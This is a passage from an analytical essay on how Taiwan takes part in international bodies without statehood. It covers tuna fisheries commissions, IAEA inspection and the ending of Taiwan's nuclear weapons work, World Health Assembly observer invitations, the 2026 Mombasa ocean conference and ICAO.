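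Taiwan became bound after the convention entered into force in 2004. Under Annex I, any fishing entity whose vessels fish for these stocks in the area may deliver a written instrument to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty documents. Thirty days later the entity is bound by "the regime established by this Convention". Taiwan delivered its instrument in late 2004.

The words "regime established by" bind Taiwan to the rules without making it a party to the treaty. China and the other parties could therefore accept Taiwan's promise without concluding a treaty with it. A boat owner faces the same rules as if Taiwan were a party, because Taiwan has to "comply with the obligations under this Convention". Taiwan can also leave on a year's notice, as any party can.

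Annex I requires no vote or invitation, so Beijing had no chance to refuse once the convention was in force. A state that is not on the original list, however, can accede only if all the parties agree to invite it. Several states instead take part as cooperating non-members, whose rights the commission sets one year at a time. In WCPFC's *Provisional Meeting Outcomes and Attachments* (2025), the 2026 rights of Thailand and Vietnam cover little more than vessels that carry fish or fuel, and El Salvador's purse seiners may spend at most 29 days on the high seas. Taiwan, which most of these governments do not recognise, has a permanent place and a much larger fishery.

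### Rights inside the Pacific commission

The convention uses two terms to separate Taiwan's rights from those of states. A "member of the Commission" can be a state or a fishing entity, while a "Contracting Party" must have joined the treaty itself. Most of the articles apply to members, but the convention reserves a few powers for Contracting Parties.

| All members, including Taiwan | Contracting Parties only |
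|---|---|
| Take part in decisions | Supply the chair and vice-chair |
| Send a representative to the scientific and compliance committees | Choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director |
| Propose amendments and object to them | Bring amendments into force by ratifying them |
| Ask a panel to review a decision | Invite further states to join |

The commission normally decides by consensus, in the same sense as the WTO. The convention always requires consensus for dividing up the catch, the budget and amendments, so Taiwan can block any of these alone. On most other matters, members can vote if consensus fails. A decision of substance then needs three-quarters of the votes in each of two groups: members of the Forum Fisheries Agency, mostly Pacific island states, and all other members. Taiwan votes in the second group and needs at least two allies there to defeat a proposal,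 because two votes are never enough.

A member that voted against a decision, or missed the meeting, can ask within 30 days for a panel of three fisheries experts to review it. The member can argue that the decision breaks the convention or that it "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against the member. Nobody has to carry out the decision during the review. If the panel recommends a change, the commission must amend its decision accordingly or revoke it. If the WTO had such a rule, Taiwan could have challenged any decision the ministers made in Yaoundé in its absence.

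States settle their disputes through the procedures of the 1995 agreement, which lead to international courts where Taiwan could not count on a hearing. Annex I therefore sends any dispute involving a fishing entity to final and binding arbitration at the request of either side, under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. In principle, Taiwan and China could each take the other to arbitration over tuna.

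The choice of terms leaves a gap in the protection of Taiwan's waters. Every member must stop its boats from fishing without permission in the waters of any "Contracting Party", which, read literally, does not cover the sea around Taiwan. Another article partly fills this gap by letting any "member" require a boat's government to investigate when the boat is on the high seas and appears to have poached in that member's waters.

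Under the last paragraph of Annex I, the annex's provisions on participation are "solely" for the purposes of the convention, so nobody can cite them as proof that Taiwan is a state. Taipei does not always use the official name. The cover of its 2026 report to the commission has "Chinese Taipei", but inside, the Fisheries Agency refers to "Taiwanese tuna fisheries" and to research that the "government of Taiwan" commissioned.

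### Who may board a Taiwanese boat

On the high seas, a ship normally answers only to the government whose flag it flies, but members of the Pacific commission have agreed to let one another's inspectors board their fishing boats there. Taiwan takes part as a fishing entity, and the boarding procedures apply "in their entirety" between a Contracting Party and a fishing entity only after the Contracting Party has notified the commission. The members adopted this condition in 2006 and kept it in paragraph 6 of the current rules, WCPFC's *CMM 2025-07 06*. Those rules took effect on 3 February 2026, according to WCPFC's *Related Obligations*.

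According to the WCPFC's list, seven governments had sent notifications by November 2025, and China was not among them. New Zealand and the Cook Islands sent theirs in 2008, the United States, Japan and France in 2009, Australia in 2010 and Canada in 2023. Taiwan usually replied with its own letter within a month.

This suits both governments. Beijing avoids accepting Taiwanese officers on Chinese boats, which would look like an act of state authority, and Taipei avoids giving Chinese patrol ships a treaty right to board Taiwanese boats. The North Pacific Fisheries Commission uses the same method. Its *Member Notification* records an exchange of letters between South Korea and Taiwan in July 2025.

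This arrangement makes enforcement uneven, because an inspector's powers over a Taiwanese boat depend on which government sent the inspector. The book *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries* has a chapter on the "problematic consequences" of such enforcement, with a section on fishing entities' "confusing legal status" in the Pacific procedures. The problem is limited, since boarding is only one of several checks. Taiwan must also report its catches, fit its high-seas boats with satellite transmitters and take independent observers on board, and none of these duties depends on a separate notification. Observers sail on all of its purse seiners, but on its far more numerous longliners they covered only about 11 percent of fishing effort in 2025.

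### The extended commission for southern bluefin tuna

The Pacific negotiators were writing a new treaty and could add an annex for Taiwan. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna already had a treaty, which Australia, Japan and New Zealand had signed in 1993 and only states could join. Taiwan was catching a good deal of this expensive tuna outside the commission's quotas.

In 2001 the commission passed a resolution creating a second body, the Extended Commission, instead of amending the treaty. Its members are the treaty's parties and any fishing entity they admit, and it does the same work as the original commission, including setting quotas. Taiwan joined in 2002 with a full vote. The Extended Commission's decisions become decisions of the original commission unless the original commission decides otherwise. In practice the two meet together, and the real discussion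 takes place in the extended body. A CCSBT paper on boarding procedures accordingly defines "Member" as a member of the Extended Commission. The paper also contains the same clause on notifications as the Pacific rules.

Taiwan has a better name in this commission, "the Fishing Entity of Taiwan", probably because China is not a member. In the South Pacific, where China does take part, Taiwan signed the final act of the negotiations as the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity", according to SPRFMO (2023), the region's fisheries organisation. It is listed last, after the United States and out of alphabetical order.

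The southern bluefin model is quicker to set up, because a resolution needs no ratification, but it is less secure. Taiwan's rights in the Pacific are part of a treaty that the parties can amend only by a consensus that includes Taiwan. Its rights in the Extended Commission depend on a resolution by a body in which it has no vote. The parties promised to consult the Extended Commission before changing a member's status there, but they could still make the change.

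### Nuclear inspection after 1971

The Republic of China was a founding member of the IAEA in 1957. The United States sold it reactors and fuel only on condition that someone checked how Taiwan used them. In January 1970 the Republic of China ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which governments without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing.

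An inspection agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA came into force on 6 December 1971. Three days later the agency's board recognised the PRC as the only government with the right to represent China. Taiwan was no longer a member, but the agency has continued to apply the agreement, along with a separate one from 1969 that covered a research reactor from Canada. It does so on the basis that its relations with the authorities in Taiwan are non-governmental.

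Under three-way agreements of this kind, the supplier has the right to inspect what it sells but suspends that right while the IAEA inspects in its place. If the IAEA stopped, the United States would regain its right to inspect. Taiwan therefore could not escape inspection by pointing out that the IAEA no longer recognised its government, and the agency's members could not end inspection by refusing to deal with Taipei.

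Washington's switch of recognition to Beijing in 1979 threatened the agreement again, but the Taiwan Relations Act kept earlier agreements with Taipei in force under American law. In 2014, the two sides' unofficial offices signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that also relies on IAEA inspection.

Beijing, which joined the IAEA in 1984, had little reason to attack the arrangement, since no government had more to fear from a Taiwanese bomb. Most of the bodies Taiwan wants to join are different, because Beijing loses little by keeping Taiwan out.

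The IAEA's reports refer to "Taiwan, China". In a 2025 report on safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting checks), the name is in a footnote that reads, in full, "And Taiwan, China". In the next footnote, the agency explains that the report's wording, "including the numbers cited", implies no opinion on legal status, so even a count of states does not commit it to a position. According to the same report, three states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not yet brought the required inspection agreements into force. The agency does not count Taiwan as a state but has inspected it for decades.

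Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about the nuclear material in each place it inspects. The strongest, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, including any that a government might not have declared. For 2024, the agency reached it for 75 states. For another 61 that had accepted the same wider access, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in a statement to the agency's board that the agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some material declared earlier. The agency reports on Taiwan separately and does not include it in its count of states. It first drew the broader conclusion for Taiwan for 2006, and repeated it in the years that followed. Taiwan shut down its last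 operating power reactor in May 2025, but inspectors still have to account for the spent fuel.

### How Taiwan's weapons work ended

Taiwan's military took up the idea of a nuclear weapon after the PRC tested its first bomb in October 1964. The research reactor from Canada started up in 1973. It used natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to producing plutonium. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a reactor of the same type. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which ran Taiwan's Canadian reactor, also worked on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel.

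The inspection rules did not forbid any of this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Inspectors check whether nuclear material has gone missing, not why a government wants a laboratory, so a country can come close to building a bomb without breaking a rule.

The United States acted on its suspicions in 1976. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised the American ambassador that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. American officials were not satisfied, and in 1977 American experts inspected the institute. Taiwan temporarily closed the reactor and dismantled its reprocessing laboratory at American insistence. American officials confronted Chiang again in 1978 over research on uranium enrichment, the other way to make bomb material. They had strong leverage because Taiwan's power stations depended on American fuel and its armed forces on American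 weapons.

Weapons-related research nevertheless continued in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel, deputy director of the institute and CIA informant, provided the evidence that ended it. He left for the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later, and Washington pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to stop the work. Taiwan permanently closed the research reactor that year and gave up its heavy water. There is no public evidence that Taiwan ever built a weapon.

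American pressure stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and again in 1988. The IAEA could not have done so alone. If its board finds that a government has broken its obligations, it can report this to the UN Security Council, where Beijing has a veto and Taipei has no seat. The agency also had no fuel or weapons to withhold.

Inspection still made a difference because the agency kept count of the reactor's fuel. Taiwan could not use the fuel for a bomb without deceiving the inspectors or openly defying them, and either would have put its electricity supply and its alliance at risk. The count would have deterred a government that did not depend on the United States much less. A spy made the decisive discovery in 1988, and inspectors with access only to declared sites might well have missed it.

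### Duties without an equal voice

In the Pacific commission, Taiwan's position differs little from a state's. It cannot chair the commission or ratify an amendment, but it can block a decision on how to divide the catch, which matters far more to its fleet. This weakens the objection, at least for this commission, that Taiwan accepts the same duties as states while others keep the top positions.

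The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, is a better example for the critics. Taiwan takes part there as a cooperating non-member, without a vote. In 2005 the commission cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna quota for the following year from 16,500 tonnes to 4,600, as punishment for overfishing and for disguising where its boats had caught their fish. Taiwan could only argue against the decision. It still has to account for its conduct, and in a recent set of ICCAT compliance papers it answers questions from the European Union alongside states such as Angola and Belize. The evidence against the fleet in 2005 was strong, so a vote might not have saved the quota. But the commission's parties evidently saw that the general arrangement was unfair, since in 2019 they adopted treaty amendments to give fishing entities a part in decisions.

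Taiwan chose to accept these duties, but it had limited freedom to refuse. The Pacific convention allows for trade measures against "any State or entity" whose boats undermine the rules, and a fleet that sells most of its catch abroad cannot easily risk them.

The objection is strongest in the nuclear case, where Taiwan has no seat on the IAEA's board or at its annual conference. Taiwan had no part in the board's 1997 decision to adopt stricter inspection standards, but it accepted the new measures anyway. It influences the terms through the US government, which has its own interests. In its 2014 agreement with the United States, Taiwan gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. Japan, an IAEA member that also buys American nuclear technology, has kept the right to do both.

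## The World Health Assembly: attendance by yearly invitation

Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting that governs the WHO, as an observer called "Chinese Taipei" from 2009 to 2016. It could attend only because the WHO's Director-General sent an invitation each year, and in 2017 the Director-General didn't send one. Taiwan never had the protection there that it has at the Pacific tuna commission, where other governments could remove it only by amending a treaty, which they cannot do without Taiwan's agreement.

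Unlike a right, an invitation can lapse without anyone making a decision. When Taiwan's invitation lapsed in 2017, the assembly did not vote to expel it, and the WHO did not have to change a rule.

### How Taiwan got its invitation

From 1997, governments that recognised Taipei regularly proposed that the assembly invite Taiwan as an observer. The General Committee, which settles the assembly's agenda, typically rejected the proposals. It cited Resolution 25.1 of 1972, in which the assembly followed the UN in recognising the PRC as China's only representative. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) traces the campaign through documents and interviews, mostly with people on the Taiwanese side.

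Taiwan's government tried less provocative names, moving from "Republic of China (Taiwan)" to "health authorities of Taiwan" and then "Taiwan, health entity", which resembles the "fishing entity" of the tuna treaties. But Taiwan had less to bargain with in health than in fishing, since it would try to control disease at home whether or not the WHO let it in. In 2007 it applied for full membership as "Taiwan" but failed. Some allies that had backed observer status would not support the bid.

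Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang became president in 2008 and endorsed the 1992 Consensus. On 28 April 2009 the WHO faxed Taiwan's health minister, Yeh Ching-chuan, an invitation to the following month's assembly. The invitation gave Taiwanese representatives their first formal status in any part of the UN system since 1972.

Yeh led the delegation himself. The delegates could join debates on the floor, attend side meetings and lobby member states, but they could not vote.

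### A thin legal basis

Herington and Lee distinguish three kinds of observer at the assembly. The Holy See attends as a non-member state. Palestinian representatives attend under an assembly resolution. Others, such as the Red Cross federation and the Order of Malta, attend at the Director-General's yearly invitation, and Taiwan joined this last group.

According to Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, the Director-General's power to invite Taiwan comes from Rule 3 of the assembly's rules of procedure and from past practice. Past practice is the stronger basis, because Taiwan did not clearly fit any of the categories mentioned in Rule 3: states that have applied to join, states that have signed the WHO's constitution without accepting it, and territories with a pending application for associate membership. The American law professor deLisle (2009) reports in *Taiwan in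 the World Health Assembly* that sceptics at the time considered the power "thin, vague and contestable".

Ma's government answered that every participant technically attends by annual invitation. This was misleading, because the Director-General had to notify member states of each assembly but did not have to invite Taiwan.

### The 2005 memorandum

Four years before the first invitation, the WHO's Secretariat had signed a memorandum of understanding with China about contacts with Taiwan. The two sides did not publish it, but a document on how to carry it out became public. Herington and Lee draw on that document for the main terms:

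- Taiwanese officials could attend WHO technical meetings only in a personal capacity, and only after China's health ministry approved.
- The WHO would not invite Taiwanese officials of director-general rank or above to the assembly or other meetings.

Before 2005, Taiwanese health officials had attended some technical meetings as advisers to the WHO. The memorandum also allowed the WHO to send experts to Taiwan if a serious outbreak hit, according to UNPO's *WHO Agrees to Visit Taiwan if Needed* (2005). China's health minister announced the agreement to the 2005 assembly and insisted that Taiwan could not attend even as an observer, according to UNPO's *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*.

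The memorandum came while governments were revising the International Health Regulations, the WHO's main legal instrument against the spread of disease. Under the regulations, each government names a contact point for outbreaks. Herington and Lee report that the memorandum was seen as Beijing's way to prevent a direct link between the WHO and a contact point in Taipei.

Taipei protested that Beijing had no right to make arrangements with the WHO on its behalf. But the United States had helped to shape the text, which called the island "Taiwan, China". *Cables show US' role in WHO-China MOU* (Shih, 2011) describes leaked American cables that mention "considerable effort" by Washington in the negotiations and show American officials repeatedly urging Taipei not to publish the text.

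In May 2009, days before the first delegation left for Geneva, Ma told a television interviewer that he did not know whether the memorandum existed, the Taipei Times reported. His foreign ministry later confirmed that the memorandum existed and that the WHO was applying it.

The invitation to the assembly went beyond the memorandum, since a minister far outranks a director-general. Beijing had evidently agreed to relax its conditions for one meeting a year, but it kept them for the WHO's everyday work.

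### Two names for one delegation

In May 2011 DPP legislator Kuan Bi-ling released an internal WHO memo dated 14 September 2010. It came from Anne Marie Worning, executive director of the Director-General's office, and its title referred to "the Taiwan Province of China", according to the protest letter printed by the Taipei Times (2011).

In January 2009, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan invited Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control to serve as a contact point under the International Health Regulations (IHR). Taiwanese officials praised the wording of her letter, which was addressed to the agency's director "in Taipei". However, an internal WHO memo on applying the regulations to Taiwan stated that "Taiwan, as a province of China, cannot be party to the IHR", as quoted in *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR* (Chao, 2011). The memo also made the procedures for dealing with Taiwan subject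 to Beijing's approval, the Taipei Times reported. Staff were to avoid the name "Taiwan".

Taiwan's health department protested to Chan, and the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, objected that no UN organisation could settle Taiwan's position by itself. Taiwan went on attending under the agreed name, "Chinese Taipei", though the Secretariat had not kept to that name in its own documents.

### Why the invitations stopped

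Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP won the presidency in January 2016. The WHO sent that year's invitation on 6 May, two weeks before she took office. For the first time, the invitation cited UN Resolution 2758 and the one-China principle. According to *WHO's 'one China' statement unilateral* (Tang, Lu and Low, 2016), Ma's outgoing government called this a unilateral statement of the WHO's position. The government said that Taiwan attended on the basis of the 1992 understanding, in which each side could interpret "one China" differently.

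Tsai's government sent a delegation but would not endorse that understanding. Beijing suspended official dialogue with Taipei. When online registration for the next assembly closed on 8 May 2017, Taiwan had not received an invitation. China's health minister, Li Bin, said that the one-China principle "must be observed". *Chinese mainland responds to Taiwan’s absence at World Health Assembly*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called Taiwan's earlier attendance a special arrangement based on that principle.

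On 12 May a WHO official, Timothy Armstrong, told reporters that the organisation had not invited Taiwan because there was no "cross-strait understanding". In *Republic of China (Taiwan) rejects WHO characterization of its participation*, Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denounced this as bowing to pressure from one member. A WHO spokesman gave the same explanation in 2019.

In 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, told reporters that directors-general issue invitations only "when it's clear that member states support doing so". He said that members now had "divergent views" on inviting Taiwan, so the assembly would have to decide, The Hill reported.

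Chen replied that in 2009 the Director-General had not asked the assembly before inviting Taiwan, and that no rule had changed since. Washington agreed that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had "every legal power and precedent" to include Taiwan, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Exclusion From the World Health Assembly*. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, disagreed. In Health Policy Watch's *Taiwan the contested bone of global health diplomacy amid pandemic mayhem*, he compared such an invitation to inviting a Swiss canton without the federal government's consent.

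Burci's comparison assumes the point in dispute, since Switzerland governs its cantons and Beijing does not govern Taiwan. Solomon's account is easier to defend. Chan could invite Taiwan in 2009 without a vote because Beijing had agreed and no important member objected. To do the same, Tedros would have had to defy one of the WHO's most powerful members, relying on a doubtful reading of the rules. But this is a reason for caution rather than a legal bar, and it lets any sufficiently powerful member block an invitation by objecting. An assembly resolution, like the one for the Palestinians, would give Taiwan a stronger basis for attending, but Taipei's allies have not been able to get one.

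### The assembly of May 2026

The 79th assembly opened in Geneva on 18 May 2026, and Taiwan's allies again proposed adding an agenda item on inviting Taiwan as an observer. The assembly heard two speakers for the proposal and two against, its usual format for this dispute, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*.

Palau's vice president and health minister, Raynold Oilouch, argued that Taiwan's exclusion weakened disease surveillance and delayed information sharing. Paraguay's deputy health minister, José Ortellado, called Taiwan a "responsible and effective partner in public health". China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, answered that the one-China principle governed the matter, and a Pakistani diplomat supported him. A Chinese delegate said that Beijing did not agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WHO members reject proposal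 to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*, Reuters).

The assembly's president, the Dominican health minister Víctor Elías Atallah Lajam, then left the item off the agenda. The General Committee and the full assembly had both rejected it, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026). Because the dispute was about the agenda, delegates never fully debated the invitation itself. Taiwan missed the assembly for the tenth year in a row.

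Beijing said an overwhelming majority of countries had expressed support for its position, some in letters to the Director-General. In September a Taiwanese weekly published what appeared to be internal Chinese diplomatic documents about those letters. According to 三立新聞網, the documents describe Chinese officials drafting joint letters to the WHO, including the arguments, for friendly governments to sign. 胡 (2026) reports in *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* that the preparations began weeks before the assembly.

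Nobody has confirmed that the documents are genuine. Even if they are, a government that signs a Chinese draft has still taken Beijing's side, and drafting letters for allies is ordinary diplomacy. But the letters would be weaker evidence of what those governments would do without being asked.

### Access to technical meetings

Beijing claims that Taiwan's experts can join the WHO's technical work, and it has offered some evidence. Over the year to May 2026 it approved applications from 18 Taiwanese experts, on subjects including vaccine development and digital health. In 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called the approval process "smooth", according to China Daily.

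Taipei calls this claim false and complains that the WHO rejects a high proportion of its applications. The most detailed figures are old. In 2011 Taiwan applied to take part in 21 working panels and technical activities. The WHO accepted eight of the applications, rejected nine and did not answer the other four. Herington and Lee report that Taiwanese representatives attended 21 of roughly 1,000 technical meetings between 2005 and 2008.

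The second figure may exaggerate the limits on Taiwan's access, since no government sends people to every meeting and the total includes many that Taiwan may not have wanted to attend. The 2011 figures are more informative, because most of Taiwan's applications failed even though relations were good and it was an observer at the time. Beijing's figure is hard to judge because it gives the number of experts approved but not the number who applied.

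The US State Department similarly concluded in a 2013 report, quoted in Brookings' *Challenges and opportunities for Taiwan’s global health diplomacy*, that observer status had "not resulted in greater technical involvement". Approvals also tended to arrive late, which left experts little time to prepare. Under the memorandum, experts attended as individuals, so Taiwan's health authorities could not count on sending the official responsible for a subject.

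### Outbreak alerts, from SARS to COVID-19

The 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, gave Taiwan its strongest argument for taking part. Taiwan had 680 cases and 81 deaths. Taipei tried to notify the WHO directly, but the WHO's official notifications reached Taiwan late, and political objections delayed technical help. Focus Taiwan reported that Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's Director-General during the outbreak, later recalled sending experts to Taiwan despite China's opposition.

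It is harder to show that the delay caused deaths. Herington and Lee's interviewees thought Taiwan had coped relatively well, and its health officials regarded the WHO's expertise as useful but not essential. The episode's clearest effect was diplomatic, because China's secrecy about the disease won Taiwan sympathy abroad.

Taiwan has had a contact point under the health regulations since 2009, and Beijing describes the resulting exchange of information as "unimpeded". The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' groups, has complained that the WHO's portal for the regulations omits the contact point's details. Governments that rely on the portal may therefore not know whom to call in Taipei.

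COVID-19 tested the arrangement. On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control emailed the WHO about news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan. The agency said the patients had been isolated, and it asked for any information the WHO could share. It published the email in April 2020, after a public argument over the email's meaning.

Taipei said that any health professional would have understood from the word "isolated" that the disease might spread between people, and complained that it had not received an adequate answer. The WHO replied that the email never mentioned transmission between people. The WHO was right about the wording. Taiwan had passed on a worrying detail and asked a question, but it had not given a warning.

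Taiwan's message reached the WHO through the contact point, and the dispute was over what the WHO sent back. A seat at the assembly would not have settled this, because the assembly meets in May and the response in the first days of an outbreak depends on officials answering one another's messages. Taiwan's campaign often treats the seat and the alerts as one issue, which makes it easier for Beijing to cite the contact point as proof that Taiwan lacks nothing.

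### A gain or a bad precedent

Ma's party argued that Taiwan had almost every right of a member except the vote and could use the assembly as a model for other bodies. The DPP answered that the terms gave Taiwan the same standing as a non-governmental organisation and that Ma had won an invitation Beijing could withdraw. A critic quoted in the Taipei Times in 2011 thought China had moved from containing Taiwan to building a legal framework around it.

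deLisle identified the weakness in the arrangement before the first delegation had even taken its seat. The Director-General had written to Taipei on the understanding that both governments accepted the terms, which confirmed Beijing as the gatekeeper. A yearly meeting also gave Beijing a regular occasion to reconsider. To remove Taiwan from a permanent body such as the WTO, Beijing would have to start a procedure and win it.

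The critics were right that the arrangement would not last. Their claim that the invitation made Taiwan dependent on Beijing was less convincing, because the 2005 memorandum already required Beijing's approval and the assembly had turned Taiwan away for more than a decade before 2009. Refusing the invitation would have kept Taiwan out of the assembly without making later invitations easier to get.

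Both sides now cite those eight years as a precedent. According to OCAC News, Taipei denies Beijing's claim that the invitations rested on the one-China principle and attributes them to need, international support and goodwill on both sides of the strait. Taipei's supporters add that the WHO seated a Taiwanese delegation eight times without breaking Resolution 2758. This is a good argument against the claim that the rules forbid an invitation, but no Director-General has sent one over Beijing's objection.

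The practical gain was modest. Taiwan's minister could speak at the assembly and meet other ministers, but its experts still had trouble getting into the meetings where the WHO does its technical work. A government offered the same terms might do better to trade the seat at the yearly meeting for a guaranteed place in the working groups, if the other side would agree.

### The ocean conference in Mombasa

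At the WHO, Taiwan can at least appeal to a constitution, rules of procedure and eight years of practice. It had much less to appeal to at the Our Ocean Conference, where governments, scientists and campaigners discuss marine protection. The conference is a series of meetings with no founding treaty and no members, so attendance depends largely on the organisers and the host country.

Kenya hosted the 11th conference in Mombasa in June 2026. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan withdraws from ocean conference after Kenya detains delegates* (2026), Kenya revoked the Taiwanese scientists' visas and also detained two delegation members after turning them away from a fringe event, and Taiwan withdrew on 16 June. Taiwan's Ocean Affairs Council said the authorities had held some participants' passports and phones for more than 20 hours.

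Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung accused Kenya of stretching its interpretation of "one China" so far that it kept Taiwanese people out of a meeting. Kenyan officials and the organisers did not answer questions from Reuters, so there is no public account of who gave the order or why Kenya had granted the visas.

Taiwan had no membership to invoke in Mombasa, unlike at the WTO meeting in Cameroon. The people Kenya kept out included scientists, and Beijing cites Taiwanese scientists' access to WHO meetings as proof of its goodwill. China's foreign ministry still said it "highly appraises Kenya" for upholding the one-China principle, The Straits Times reported.

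## ICAO and Interpol: what exclusion means in practice

Taiwan was invited to the World Health Assembly every year for eight years, but it has attended the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for air travel, only once since 1971. It has been outside Interpol, through which national police forces exchange information, since 1984. Airliners still cross Taiwan's airspace under ICAO's safety rules, and foreign police still work with Taiwan's detectives. Both depend on substitutes for membership, some of which work much better than others.

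### Why Taiwan cannot join ICAO

The Chicago Convention of 1944 founded ICAO. Article 92, in the copy on the online law library PacLII, opens the convention to members of the United Nations, states associated with them and states that stayed neutral in the Second World War. Under Article 93, any other state needs the approval of the UN and a four-fifths vote of ICAO's assembly. The convention has no category like the WTO's "separate customs territory" or the tuna treaties' "fishing entity".

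The application procedure alone would keep Taiwan from joining ICAO. ICAO's instructions for new members include a model letter for a head of state, head of government or foreign minister to sign and send to the US State Department, which keeps the treaty documents. The US government does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and it generally supports Taiwan's participation in states-only bodies without membership.

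ICAO's members could amend the convention to admit other kinds of participant, but that takes a two-thirds vote of the assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members. In October 2016 they agreed to enlarge the Council, ICAO's governing body, from 36 seats to 40. The change came into force on 12 June 2026 (Thome, 2026, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*). Adding those four seats took almost ten years. A clause written for Taiwan would probably take longer, and Beijing would campaign against it.

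The Republic of China signed the convention in 1944 and lost its place after the UN passed Resolution 2758 in 1971. Under Article 93 *bis*, a state that the UN expels automatically leaves ICAO as well. But Resolution 2758 changed which government represented China and did not expel a state. The ICAO Council followed that November by recognising Beijing's representatives. China's membership continued, so Taipei had nothing to appeal against.

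### One assembly as a guest

ICAO requires its members to be states, but it can invite others to its meetings. In 2013 the Council's president, Roberto Kobeh González, invited Taiwan's aviation officials to the assembly in Montreal as guests. The Georgia Straight's *Taiwan attends International Civil Aviation Organization event* reports that those invited included Shen Chi, the head of Taiwan's aviation authority. The delegation's name, "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration", referred to an agency rather than a government.

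Taiwan's delegation received less than observer status, although the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes its members as observers. Washington had wanted observer status for Taiwan, and a US law passed that July required the State Department to draw up a strategy for getting it.

Heritage believes that Beijing supported the invitation partly to help the Kuomintang, which then governed Taiwan. The assembly normally meets every three years, and by the next one, in 2016, the Democratic Progressive Party was in power. ICAO did not invite Taiwan that year. A spokesman said at the time that ICAO had made arrangements for Taiwan to attend the previous assembly but that there were none for this one. ICAO has not invited Taiwan since, including to the assembly of September 2025.

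The secretary general's nationality is a poor explanation for why ICAO has not invited Taiwan. Critics often blame Fang Liu, the Chinese national who held the post from 2015 to 2021, but ICAO did not invite Taiwan in 2022 or 2025 either, under her Colombian successor. Liu's nationality may explain why ICAO blocked social media users who asked about Taiwan's exclusion in 2020, an episode that Heritage cites from a State Department report.

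### Safety rules at second hand

Taiwan's controllers manage the Taipei flight information region, a block of airspace in which they guide aircraft and issue safety warnings. Governments divide the world's airspace, including the air above the high seas, into such regions. Running one is a duty and does not make the airspace national territory. The 2013 US law gives the Taipei region's area as 176,000 square nautical miles, roughly 17 times Taiwan's land area, and its traffic as more than a million flights a year. The region borders others run from Japan, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Shanghai, and controllers on each side must hand aircraft over to each other every few minutes.

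Annexes to the convention set out ICAO's technical standards on matters such as pilot licences and the distance between aircraft. The Council adopts each annex or amendment by a two-thirds vote and sends it to the member states. It takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of members register disapproval.

Taiwan gets no official copy of ICAO's annexes and cannot register disapproval of them. It can still read them because ICAO publishes them. Taiwan's Civil Aviation Act lets its aviation authority adopt international standards into domestic rules. Taiwan's airlines also learn of changes through their trade association, aircraft makers and foreign regulators. They have a strong reason to keep up, since the United States and other countries can restrict airlines whose home regulator falls below ICAO's standards.

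This works fairly well for finished rules. It works less well for learning why the Council chose a rule or what it will change next, because specialists work that out in ICAO's panels before the text is public. ICAO's auditors don't inspect Taiwan either, so other governments have to rely on their own checks or on the American regulator's assessment.

### Flight routes near the median line

Reading ICAO's annexes did not help Taiwan in its dispute with China over the M503 air route. The route runs north to south through airspace managed from Shanghai, close to the median line, the unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan objected when China announced the route in 2015. After talks, China moved the flight path six nautical miles west and used it only for southbound traffic.

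On 4 January 2018, without Taipei's agreement, China opened M503 to northbound flights as well, along with three routes linking it to cities on the Chinese coast. Taipei said the link routes came too close to flights serving Kinmen and Matsu, which lie just off that coast. It could not bring a complaint to ICAO. Instead it withheld approval for 176 extra flights that two Chinese airlines had planned for the Lunar New Year, so much of the immediate disruption fell on people travelling home for the holiday. In February 2024 China also dropped the six-mile shift.

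This is a safety issue because neighbouring controllers need to agree on how to separate their traffic. But an ICAO seat would have let Taipei object to a route in Shanghai's region, not veto it. The 2015 compromise came from direct talks with Beijing, which suspended official contacts in 2016. Losing those talks probably mattered more than Taiwan's absence from ICAO.

Military drills have tested the same connections. In August 2022 China declared firing zones around Taiwan, several of them across busy flight paths. Taiwan's transport ministry arranged detours with Japan and the Philippines. They evidently did not need ICAO to put them in contact, though Japan and the Philippines each had to be willing to deal with Taipei at short notice.

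### Overflight permits in 2026

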